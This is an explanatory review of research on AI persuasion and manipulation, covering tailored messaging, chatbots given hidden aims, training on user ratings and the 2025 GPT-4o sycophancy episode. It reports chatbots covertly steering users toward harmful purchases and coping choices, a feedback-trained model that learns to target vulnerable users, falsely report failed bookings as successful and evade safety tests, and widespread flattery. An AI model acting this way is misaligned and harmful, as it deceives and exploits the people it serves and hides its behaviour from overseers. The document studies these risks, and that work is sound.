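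It is hard to make a strong message more persuasive by tailoring it. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating chatbot that personalised its arguments changed opinions less than a simple debating chatbot, and less than arguments that people just read. A version that combined personalisation with made-up statistics changed opinions most. Personal details can therefore take space from more useful content, especially in a short message. In a short message about a course, for example, a sentence about the reader's hobbies could replace a fact about the course.

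The type of information used probably explains only some of the remaining differences. Demographic facts are a crude guide to what a person cares about. People's own explanations of their opinions are much more specific, yet in the *Science* study using them increased persuasion by less than a point. For a single conversation about politics, the best estimate is that having a profile of the user makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive, perhaps by a twentieth.

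### How persuasive is AI without tailoring?

AI can still be persuasive even if tailoring adds only a little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which covered research up to May 2025, found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. But the seven studies it combined mostly used models that are now old, and only the debating experiment used personalisation.

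Newer models are clearly ahead of skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared leading models with three groups of people in text conversations about UK policies. Relative to a control group that chatted about something else, members of the public moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had done about eight hours of paid research. AI moved opinions by about 12.9 points, 4.6 more than the debaters.

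The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points afterwards, though the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers also tested whether the AI could raise money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

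In the policy conversations, the AI was told to provide information, and its advantage seems to have come from how much it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

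Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims persuade better. People may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last reason is right, quantity can partly replace tailoring, because a chatbot that can make 37 arguments may not need to know which one to choose. In the invented example, one message that mentioned both retakes and salaries would have an average effect of 3.5 points without any information about the customers, as long as each person responded to the part that suited them and ignored the rest.

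Meguellati and colleagues found a similar pattern in advertising. When the adverts matched people's personalities, participants chose the AI's version over a human writer's only 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When the adverts used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, participants chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore had a clearer advantage with adverts written for everyone, although neither figure compares tailored adverts with untailored ones.

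### What a long personal history might add

None of these experiments gave a chatbot months of someone's private conversations. A demographic profile of Dana would fit many other people and leave out her fear of failing, so we can infer little from a weak result for demographic tailoring about what a system could do with her chat history.

Teeny argues in Kellogg Insight that a system with more detailed information about people could avoid mistakes in tailoring messages to them. For example, an advertiser who knows only that someone likes science fiction might show them a trailer for a fantasy film, although they can't stand dragons and elves. Teeny also notes that most studies have tailored messages to one trait at a time, whereas AI could combine many. But he accepts that a message can become so personal that it seems invasive, in which case more information would make it less persuasive.

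Tailoring should also help more in personal advice than in politics, because the relevant arguments vary more from person to person. The main arguments for a tax are much the same whoever hears them, so one good message can work on most people. But Dana's reasons for taking a bookkeeping course depend on her money, her free time and what happened the last time she studied. If different people need to hear different things, the best message for each person should beat the best single message by more. This is a prediction from the formula, and experiments on political opinions can't confirm it or rule it out.

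A chatbot could still learn much of this by asking. If Dana explains in her first message why she dropped out, a system with no memory can respond to that as well as one with a year of her chat history. A long history adds most when it contains something relevant that she wouldn't mention this time, perhaps because she is embarrassed or doesn't see the connection. It can also be out of date, so that the message no longer fits her. In the donation experiments, messages tailored to the wrong person sometimes worked worse than untailored ones.

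## Advice that serves a hidden aim

In a debate, people expect their opponent to leave out inconvenient facts. The participants who debated GPT-4 knew which side it was defending and could discount what it said. But when Dana asks a chatbot which course to take, she assumes that it is only trying to answer her question. If it also has a hidden aim, a goal that nobody has told her about and that she wouldn't expect, she has little reason to wonder what it is leaving out.

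An adviser also has more ways to influence Dana than a debate opponent does. It can choose which courses to mention, which of her worries to dwell on and when to treat the question as settled. In a debate, the other side can raise an objection the first speaker ignored, but Dana may not know enough about bookkeeping courses to think of one. The ebook experiment showed that such influence works for small purchases. Other researchers have tested it on advice about careers, investments, health and friendships.

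### Six chatbots with different aims

Shen and colleagues based their experiment on a framework called PUPPET, which separates identifying manipulation from judging it. The criteria for identifying it are how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and how closely it targets the individual. The criteria for judging it are whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether they could reverse the decision and how much power the operator has over them. Under this framework, manipulation can therefore be well-meant, as when a chatbot secretly tries to get a lonely user to phone a friend.

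The 1,035 participants lived in the United States or the UK. Each picked a realistic request for advice, filled in a questionnaire and rated how strongly they believed a statement related to the topic, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

The harmful aims were to make users dependent on the chatbot, normalise overwork, extract personal details, promote spending and push one worldview. Each had a benign counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. At each turn of the conversation, software offered a chatbot with a hidden aim three tactics: one that played on emotions, one that used social pressure and one that exploited shortcuts in attention or reasoning. The chatbot could use one of them or none.

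The table shows the average belief shift in each group of roughly 170 people.

| Chatbot's hidden aim | With a profile of the user | Without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Benign | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| None | −0.5 points | 3.5 points |

Among the chatbots without a profile, the harmful aim added 6.2 points (9.7 − 3.5), or about 0.3 SD. Allowing for chance, the true effect is plausibly between about 2 and 11 points. This is good evidence that a chatbot can covertly steer people in one short conversation.

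Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But the benign chatbots may have failed only because people already agreed with them. Someone who rates "I should get enough rest" at 90 can move up by at most 10 points but down by as many as 90. The researchers mention this ceiling, and it is enough to explain the result even if harmful advice is not inherently more persuasive.

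### Why 16 points is the wrong measure

The average change of about 16 points, mentioned earlier, mixes steering with noise and with movement away from the chatbot's aim. Changes varied about as much with neutral chatbots (SD 22.0 points) as with chatbots that had a hidden aim (SD 22.1). If changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of 22, their average size is about 17.5 points (22 × √(2/π)), so an average of 16 is roughly what one would expect if no chatbot had steered anyone.

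The median shift followed a similar pattern, at 2 points toward the hidden aim in the four groups that had one and zero in the two that didn't. Most people barely moved toward the aim or moved away from it, and a minority who moved a long way toward it raised the average.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, and the average size of the change was again about 16 points. They take this as evidence that their findings apply to other models. But the averages could have matched just as closely if neither chatbot had steered anyone. The repeat was also too small to compare the six groups reliably, with about 19 people in each.

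### Bad purchases and bad coping

A ten-point shift in belief may not change what somebody does. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring decisions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where they asked 233 people to rate four options before and after talking to GPT-4o. One option was clearly best for the situation described, and the other three were harmful.

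Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker. The harmful options were a cheap product that resembled a scam, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

The neutral chatbot tried to help. A second had the hidden aim of promoting one particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it points for succeeding. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

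| What participants did after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

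These effects are large. For purchases, the hidden aim raised the share of people who switched to a harmful option by 33 percentage points (or about 27, using the slightly different figures in the paper's abstract). But the comparison chatbot was actively helping, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Dana would suffer both if her adviser had a hidden aim. Including a group that received no advice would have shown how much each contributed.

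The participants were also imagining themselves in somebody else's situation, the products had no names or brands, and no money was at stake. A person who has researched fitness trackers for a week and is about to spend their own money should be harder to steer towards a scam.

### Ten thousand people in three countries

The largest test is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), for which Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with a total of 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants either considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

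Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. The model was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive people or invent facts with the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned against that side switched to it, calculated from the counts in the paper.

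| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot with a covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policies and investments, both chatbots changed many more minds than the cards did. On supplements, the chatbot without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards. Participants found the chatbots in the supplement studies less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because Gemini's safety training makes it cautious about health. The supplement cards were also written as customer reviews, which people may have found unusually convincing. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results elsewhere.

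Some of the changes extended to behaviour. About 40% of those who talked to a chatbot about a policy were willing to sign a petition for the side it favoured, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. About 61% put some of a small bonus into the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52%. The chatbots made no clear difference to donations or to how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

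The cards were also one-sided, so these comparisons measure what a biased conversation adds to biased reading. Akbulut and colleagues call the outcome "persuasive efficacy" instead of manipulative efficacy because good arguments presumably changed some participants' minds.

None of these three teams tested a chatbot that pursued the same goal openly, so we can't tell how much the chatbots' success depended on hiding the goal. In the ebook experiment, warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced sponsored choices only slightly. This suggests that a chatbot may keep much of its influence even after users learn whose interests it serves.

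### A goal matters more than a list of tricks

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, giving the chatbot a list of psychological strategies made almost no difference to how many people switched to harmful options. The researchers conclude that a hidden objective is enough for a chatbot to manipulate people, even without expert instructions.

"Sufficient" is a little strong, because the chatbot without the list had more than an objective. It also had instructions to work out what the user believed, wanted and felt, and to consider weaknesses associated with their personality. GPT-4o's training data presumably included plenty about persuasion too. The experiment shows that giving such a chatbot a list of strategies adds little, but it doesn't show what effect the objective would have had without the other instructions.

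Akbulut and colleagues ran a cleaner test, since one of their chatbots received a goal and an instruction not to deceive. A second language model checked the replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other. The first chatbot was therefore over three times as likely to use such a tactic in a reply, yet the two changed about as many minds. (The counts are approximate. On a set of difficult cases, the checking model agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.)

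Gemini was less likely to succeed in conversations where it appealed more to fear or guilt, and more likely to succeed in those where it cast doubt on other sources or blamed an outside group. This is weak evidence about which tactics work, because the researchers didn't assign them at random. Gemini may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

Obvious tactics can also make users suspect a chatbot's motives. Sabour and colleagues asked participants for their impressions without mentioning ulterior motives. Among those making a purchase, 28.9% raised the possibility themselves when the chatbot had a hidden aim and the list of strategies, 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim, and none when it was neutral. Among those discussing emotional problems, fewer than 10% did so in any group. Some people may have been suspicious without writing it down, but most also called the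 chatbots helpful, including 86.8% of those who got purchase advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim.

This is worrying for anyone who supervises chatbots. A reviewer who searches an operator's system prompts for instructions to frighten or shame users might find nothing wrong with a prompt that only gives the chatbot a sales target. In the supplement studies, however, instructions to manipulate did make the chatbot noticeably more effective.

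### What a profile added

Only Shen and colleagues compared chatbots with and without a user profile while keeping the hidden aim the same. When the aim was harmful, the profile added 0.7 points (10.4 with it, 9.7 without), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.77). The profile also made no significant difference when the aim was benign.

Profiles may still help a manipulator. With groups of this size, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5, and a gain of 5 would make the harmful chatbot 50% more effective. That range includes the 0.43-point gain found in the much larger political study. Customisation looks more effective when the harmful chatbots are compared with the neutral ones, because the harmful aim added 10.9 points with a profile and 6.2 without. But chance could easily produce that gap too, and it comes almost entirely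 from a difference between the two neutral groups.

Two details make the result more informative. The chatbots without a profile had instructions to keep their advice generic and not to use what they knew about the user, which should have put them at a disadvantage. The chatbots with a profile did use it, at least in the small sample of 17 conversations that human raters checked. The raters scored personalisation from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.8 with a profile and 2.0 without.

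On the other hand, the profiles weren't very relevant to the advice. They contained demographic details, personality scores, moral values, life goals and the participant's initial opinion. Participants picked their request for advice from a set the researchers had prepared, so it might have had little to do with their own lives. The researchers also instructed the chatbot never to reveal that it had the profile, and to mention a trait only if the user had brought it up. Dana's fear of failing, by contrast, is directly relevant to the decision she is asking about.

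The other two experiments can't settle the matter. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, all three chatbots, including the neutral one, knew the participant's personality traits. The researchers describe the chatbot as tailoring its strategies, but they mean that its strategies varied by topic. It used urgency more often for purchases and pleasant feelings more often for emotional problems, which it could have done without knowing anything about the participant. They also found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful purchases. If that holds up, it could help a manipulator choose whom to target, though not what to say to them. Akbulut and colleagues had no personalised chatbot and list highly personalised manipulation as a subject for future work.

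The evidence for covert steering is much stronger than the evidence that customisation makes this steering more effective. Even the evidence for covert steering comes from single sessions in which the researchers supplied the topic and measured the result immediately. People often have weak opinions about topics like an invented supplement or someone else's quarrel, and weak opinions are presumably easier to change.

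### An adversary that practised on simulated people

Even without a profile, software can adapt to someone by learning how they respond to its actions. For example, before modern chatbots arrived, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) trained a program to steer people in simple games that involved no conversation.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting a player's next choice from the choices and outcomes so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this simulated player. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours the ones that earn a higher score. The adversary scored well when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Once it had learned to achieve this, it played against real people.

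In the first game, people repeatedly chose between options that sometimes gave a reward, and the adversary influenced which choices earned one. The second game tested whether people could hold back a response, and the third involved dealing with another player. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the adversary succeeded in all three.

With this method, a program can test any number of messages on a simulated Dana, restarting the simulation each time. This can't be done with the real Dana, because the first message may affect her response to the second. The program doesn't need to identify her as anxious, or even have a label for anxiety, as long as the simulation responds as she would.

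These games are far easier to simulate than conversations. A player has only a few possible moves and makes the same sort of choice repeatedly, whereas a chatbot can say almost anything and may get only one chance to say it. An adversary also depends on the accuracy of the simulation it practises on. In the PUPPET experiment, language models predicted belief shifts only roughly, even after reading the whole conversation. An adversary trained against a simulation of that quality would learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes as well as Dana's weaknesses, and exploiting the mistakes would not help it persuade her.

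## How training can produce manipulation that nobody intended

In the experiments described so far, someone chose what the system should steer people towards. A chatbot could also learn to manipulate its users without anyone intending it. This could happen if its training rewards users' approval or continued use and its replies can change what users approve of. Changing users would then be one way to increase the reward. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent.

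### Why changing the user can pay

Researchers describe this kind of problem as a decision process with four parts:

- the user's state at session t, written s(t), such as how much Dana relies on the chatbot;
- the chatbot's action, a(t), such as giving her sound or flattering advice;
- the reward, r(s(t), a(t)), which here is how much she approves of the session;
- the transition, a rule that determines her next state, s(t+1), from her current state and the chatbot's action.

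Training favours whichever way of choosing actions gives the highest total reward over some number of sessions, called the horizon.

Suppose sound advice earns an approval of 0.70 in every session and doesn't change how much Dana relies on the chatbot. Flattering advice earns only 0.60 at first, because she finds it slightly hollow. But she comes to rely on it, and her approval rises by 0.04 with each further session.

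| Horizon | Total approval for sound advice | Total approval for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 sessions | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| 6 sessions | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 10 sessions | 7.00 | 7.80 |

Training would favour sound advice if the reward were totalled over three sessions and flattery if it were totalled over ten, even though Dana and the reward are the same. For training to favour flattery, the system only needs to try it for long enough to receive the higher total.

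Flattery earns the system 0.18 less approval over the first three sessions but more than makes up for it later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states that a system has an incentive to influence someone only if the eventual gain in reward exceeds the reward it gives up by doing so. If Dana's approval rose by 0.02 per session instead of 0.04, flattery would earn a total of 6.90 over ten sessions, compared with 7.00 without it. The incentive therefore depends on how real users change.

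A short horizon also gives only partial protection. A system that optimised each session separately would never start flattering Dana. But if her first three sessions had been flattering for some other reason, flattery would earn 0.72 in the fourth, and the system would keep flattering her.

### Feeds that change what people like

This argument comes from work on recommender systems. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that these systems learn to change the people who use them, because a user's mind is the environment they act on. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preference changes an externality of systems that change behaviour, meaning a side effect that the system's objective leaves out.

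Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the idea in a simulation. At each step, a recommender offered a selection of items, a simulated user picked one, and the user's tastes then shifted. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised total engagement over time. They also scored the users' choices by how well they matched the users' initial tastes.

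| Recommender | Engagement, by users' tastes at the time | Engagement, by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-sighted recommender gained engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

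The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in any real feed. The researchers deliberately designed it to reward changing users' tastes. The simulated users adjusted their tastes to what they expected to be offered, and certain tastes made their choices more predictable. Real preferences are harder to observe and may also be harder to change.

The penalty reduced the problem but also some of the engagement. It discouraged shifts away from users' original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. But such a penalty can also discourage welcome changes. If a feed of good tutorials led Dana to enjoy accounting, the recommender might be penalised for it.

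### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

Language models can learn from their users' reactions too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a second language model played many users and rated the first model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained the first model, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid, and repeated the process.

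At first, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable in most of the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to drink, gamble or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, and to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

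At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users do so. Each conversation began with a note resembling a chatbot's memory, giving the user's name, job, history and character traits. The notes suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes didn't describe vulnerable users as gullible.

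A hypothetical example shows how training can favour flattering only the users who respond to it. Suppose 2% of users rate flattery at 0.90 and sound advice at 0.50, while everyone else rates flattery at 0.40 and sound advice at 0.70. The average rating is 0.696 if everyone gets sound advice, 0.410 if everyone gets flattery, and 0.704 if only the 2% get flattery. Training on these ratings would therefore produce customised manipulation that nobody had asked for. The company's staff could easily miss the change, because the average rating would rise by only 0.008.

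How far this result applies to real chatbots depends on how real people rate them. The simulated users rated the chatbot as the researchers instructed, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, which seems plausible because people like being told they are right.

The experiment also differs from the ten-session example in that each conversation had only one or two exchanges, and the therapy model never had to change anybody because it could identify people who already rewarded bad advice. For this reason, the researchers call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to users. A short horizon does not prevent gaming, because these users reward flattery from the first session. When the researchers tried horizons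 of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model's behaviour was not significantly more harmful than with short ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit weaknesses, but not that it can teach a model to cultivate them over many sessions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after a change in training. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

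The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In pre-release tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' ratings.

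This is the closest real case to the experiment by Williams and colleagues, although the thumbs ratings were one of several changes and OpenAI didn't isolate their effect. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The model had evidently learned what people immediately liked, without needing to change them first. There is also no evidence that it learned to single out vulnerable users. It seems to have flattered people indiscriminately, which probably made the problem easier to notice.

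### Do people reward sycophancy?

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour 51% of the time on average.

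The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Across this experiment and an earlier one with imagined conflicts, people rated their likelihood of returning about 13% higher after sycophantic replies.

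Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have a perverse incentive to leave sycophancy in place, because the same feature that causes harm also attracts users. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. In addition, the comparison chatbot disapproved of people's behaviour, so the results can't show whether users would prefer a flattering chatbot to one that listened kindly and then disagreed.

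Knowing about sycophancy may not help users much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. Yet participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". People can know that chatbots flatter users and still believe that a chatbot has correctly judged their own argument with their sister.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that raters preferred agreement only weakly in three large public datasets. Given how much people like agreement, we might expect the ratings that companies use in training to reward it more heavily. Paid crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and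 14.3%. Raters also often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not sycophancy.

The result from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare models, fits the worry better. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative much more often than it was less agreeable, a gap of 23 percentage points. In the five-country dataset, the gap was 2 points in the other direction. Dana has a self-image to protect when she rates advice about her own life, unlike someone rating a stranger's conversation. Ratings from users may therefore be riskier to train on than ratings from paid strangers, though the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

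Sycophancy can also arise without user ratings, because companies use language models to grade replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small model on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to promote the opposite values.

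The gap was small, and the researchers had chosen values they expected to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. But the experiment shows how a well-meant instruction to be supportive can reward a model for failing to correct people.

### Does knowing the user make it worse?

The sycophancy described so far requires no information about the user beyond the current message. If memory makes a chatbot more sycophantic, personalisation would add to the problem even without a hidden aim.

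*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

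Giving models a memory profile made from a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Neither profiles nor full chat histories made a significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the chat histories but not with the profiles.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the largest increases in sycophancy may owe more to the prompt's instruction to personalise the answer than to the user profile it supplied. Full chat histories had much smaller effects on Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, of 12 points or less. Two models also became more sycophantic after long conversations unrelated to the user, so at least some of their increase did not come from personalisation.

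In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published the newest measurements, which separate these possibilities better. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a particular fictional person. They varied what the model saw before each message and counted how often it agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the person.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
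|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 percentage points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |

Giving the chatbot the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement, but somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone can't explain the effect. A long context didn't increase agreement either unless it contained something personal. This is clearer evidence that personal information changes a chatbot's behaviour than most experiments on tailored persuasion. The profile made the chatbot less likely to challenge what users already think, whereas in those experiments chatbots were used to try to change people's minds,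 and a profile helped only slightly.

We can't assume that the same effect occurs in everyday use, because the people and their messages were synthetic. The messages also suited the profiles unusually well, whereas what a chatbot remembers about a real user is often sparse or irrelevant. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes worsened ChatGPT's sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the extra agreement changed anyone's mind. Cheng and colleagues measured changes in people's views but didn't compare chatbots with and without memory.

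### What might hold it back

Developers can train models not to be sycophantic, and some have made progress. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy, and it began testing for sycophancy before releases. In the October 2026 measurements, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Such large differences suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on how a company trains its model and is not an unavoidable result of personalisation.

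Safety training can make the problem harder to see. When Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to each round of training, the model did better on standard tests, but the examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests rarely resembled a conversation with a vulnerable user.

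The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This problem was subtler because a reviewer could easily take the question for friendly advice.

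Short training horizons should weaken the incentive to change users gradually. Training a chatbot only on ratings of single replies doesn't directly reward it for accepting lower approval today to get higher approval next month. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that a system can't practise influence that takes many steps if training stops after a few. But the relevant horizon may be longer than the one used in training. OpenAI compares versions of its models partly by how people use them. If a company kept whichever version people used most over a month, it would be selecting for effects that take a month to appear, even if it had trained each version on single replies. OpenAI doesn't say how long its comparisons last.

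Users may also leave a chatbot that flatters them. In the invented example, suppose each flattering session drives away 3% of the remaining users, while sound advice drives away nobody. Flattery would then earn an average of 6.74 over ten sessions, less than the 7.00 for sound advice. At 2%, flattery would still earn slightly more than sound advice, at 7.07. A small loss of users could therefore remove the incentive to flatter, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to a flattering chatbot.

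Users might change their opinion of advice once they have lived with it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than usual to conversations with Claude that had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. When conversations actually distorted users' value judgements or actions, the share was substantially lower than usual. Training on later feedback could therefore teach a model to avoid some harms that immediate ratings reward. But when conversations distorted users' beliefs, the share was still higher than usual, perhaps because people who have come to believe something false don't know that there is anything to complain about.

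## What repeated use does over days and weeks

Most experiments so far have measured people's opinions minutes after a single conversation. A manipulator gains little if Dana changes her mind about a course on Monday and changes it back by Friday. Slow manipulation is a threat only if each conversation's effect lasts for some time, or if later conversations add to it.

### How long one conversation lasts

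Part of the effect usually lasts for weeks. In the large *Science* study of political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports a similar result from Lin and others, whose chatbot moved US voters' support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. About a third of that shift remained weeks later.

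*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how persuasion fades, from a pilot for a longer experiment. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, which could be chance.

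| Topic of the conversation | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| US presidential candidates | Some weeks | About a third |
| UK policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Social media and mental health | About 9 weeks | 16%, possibly none |
| UK policies, with newer models | 5–10 months | 14% |

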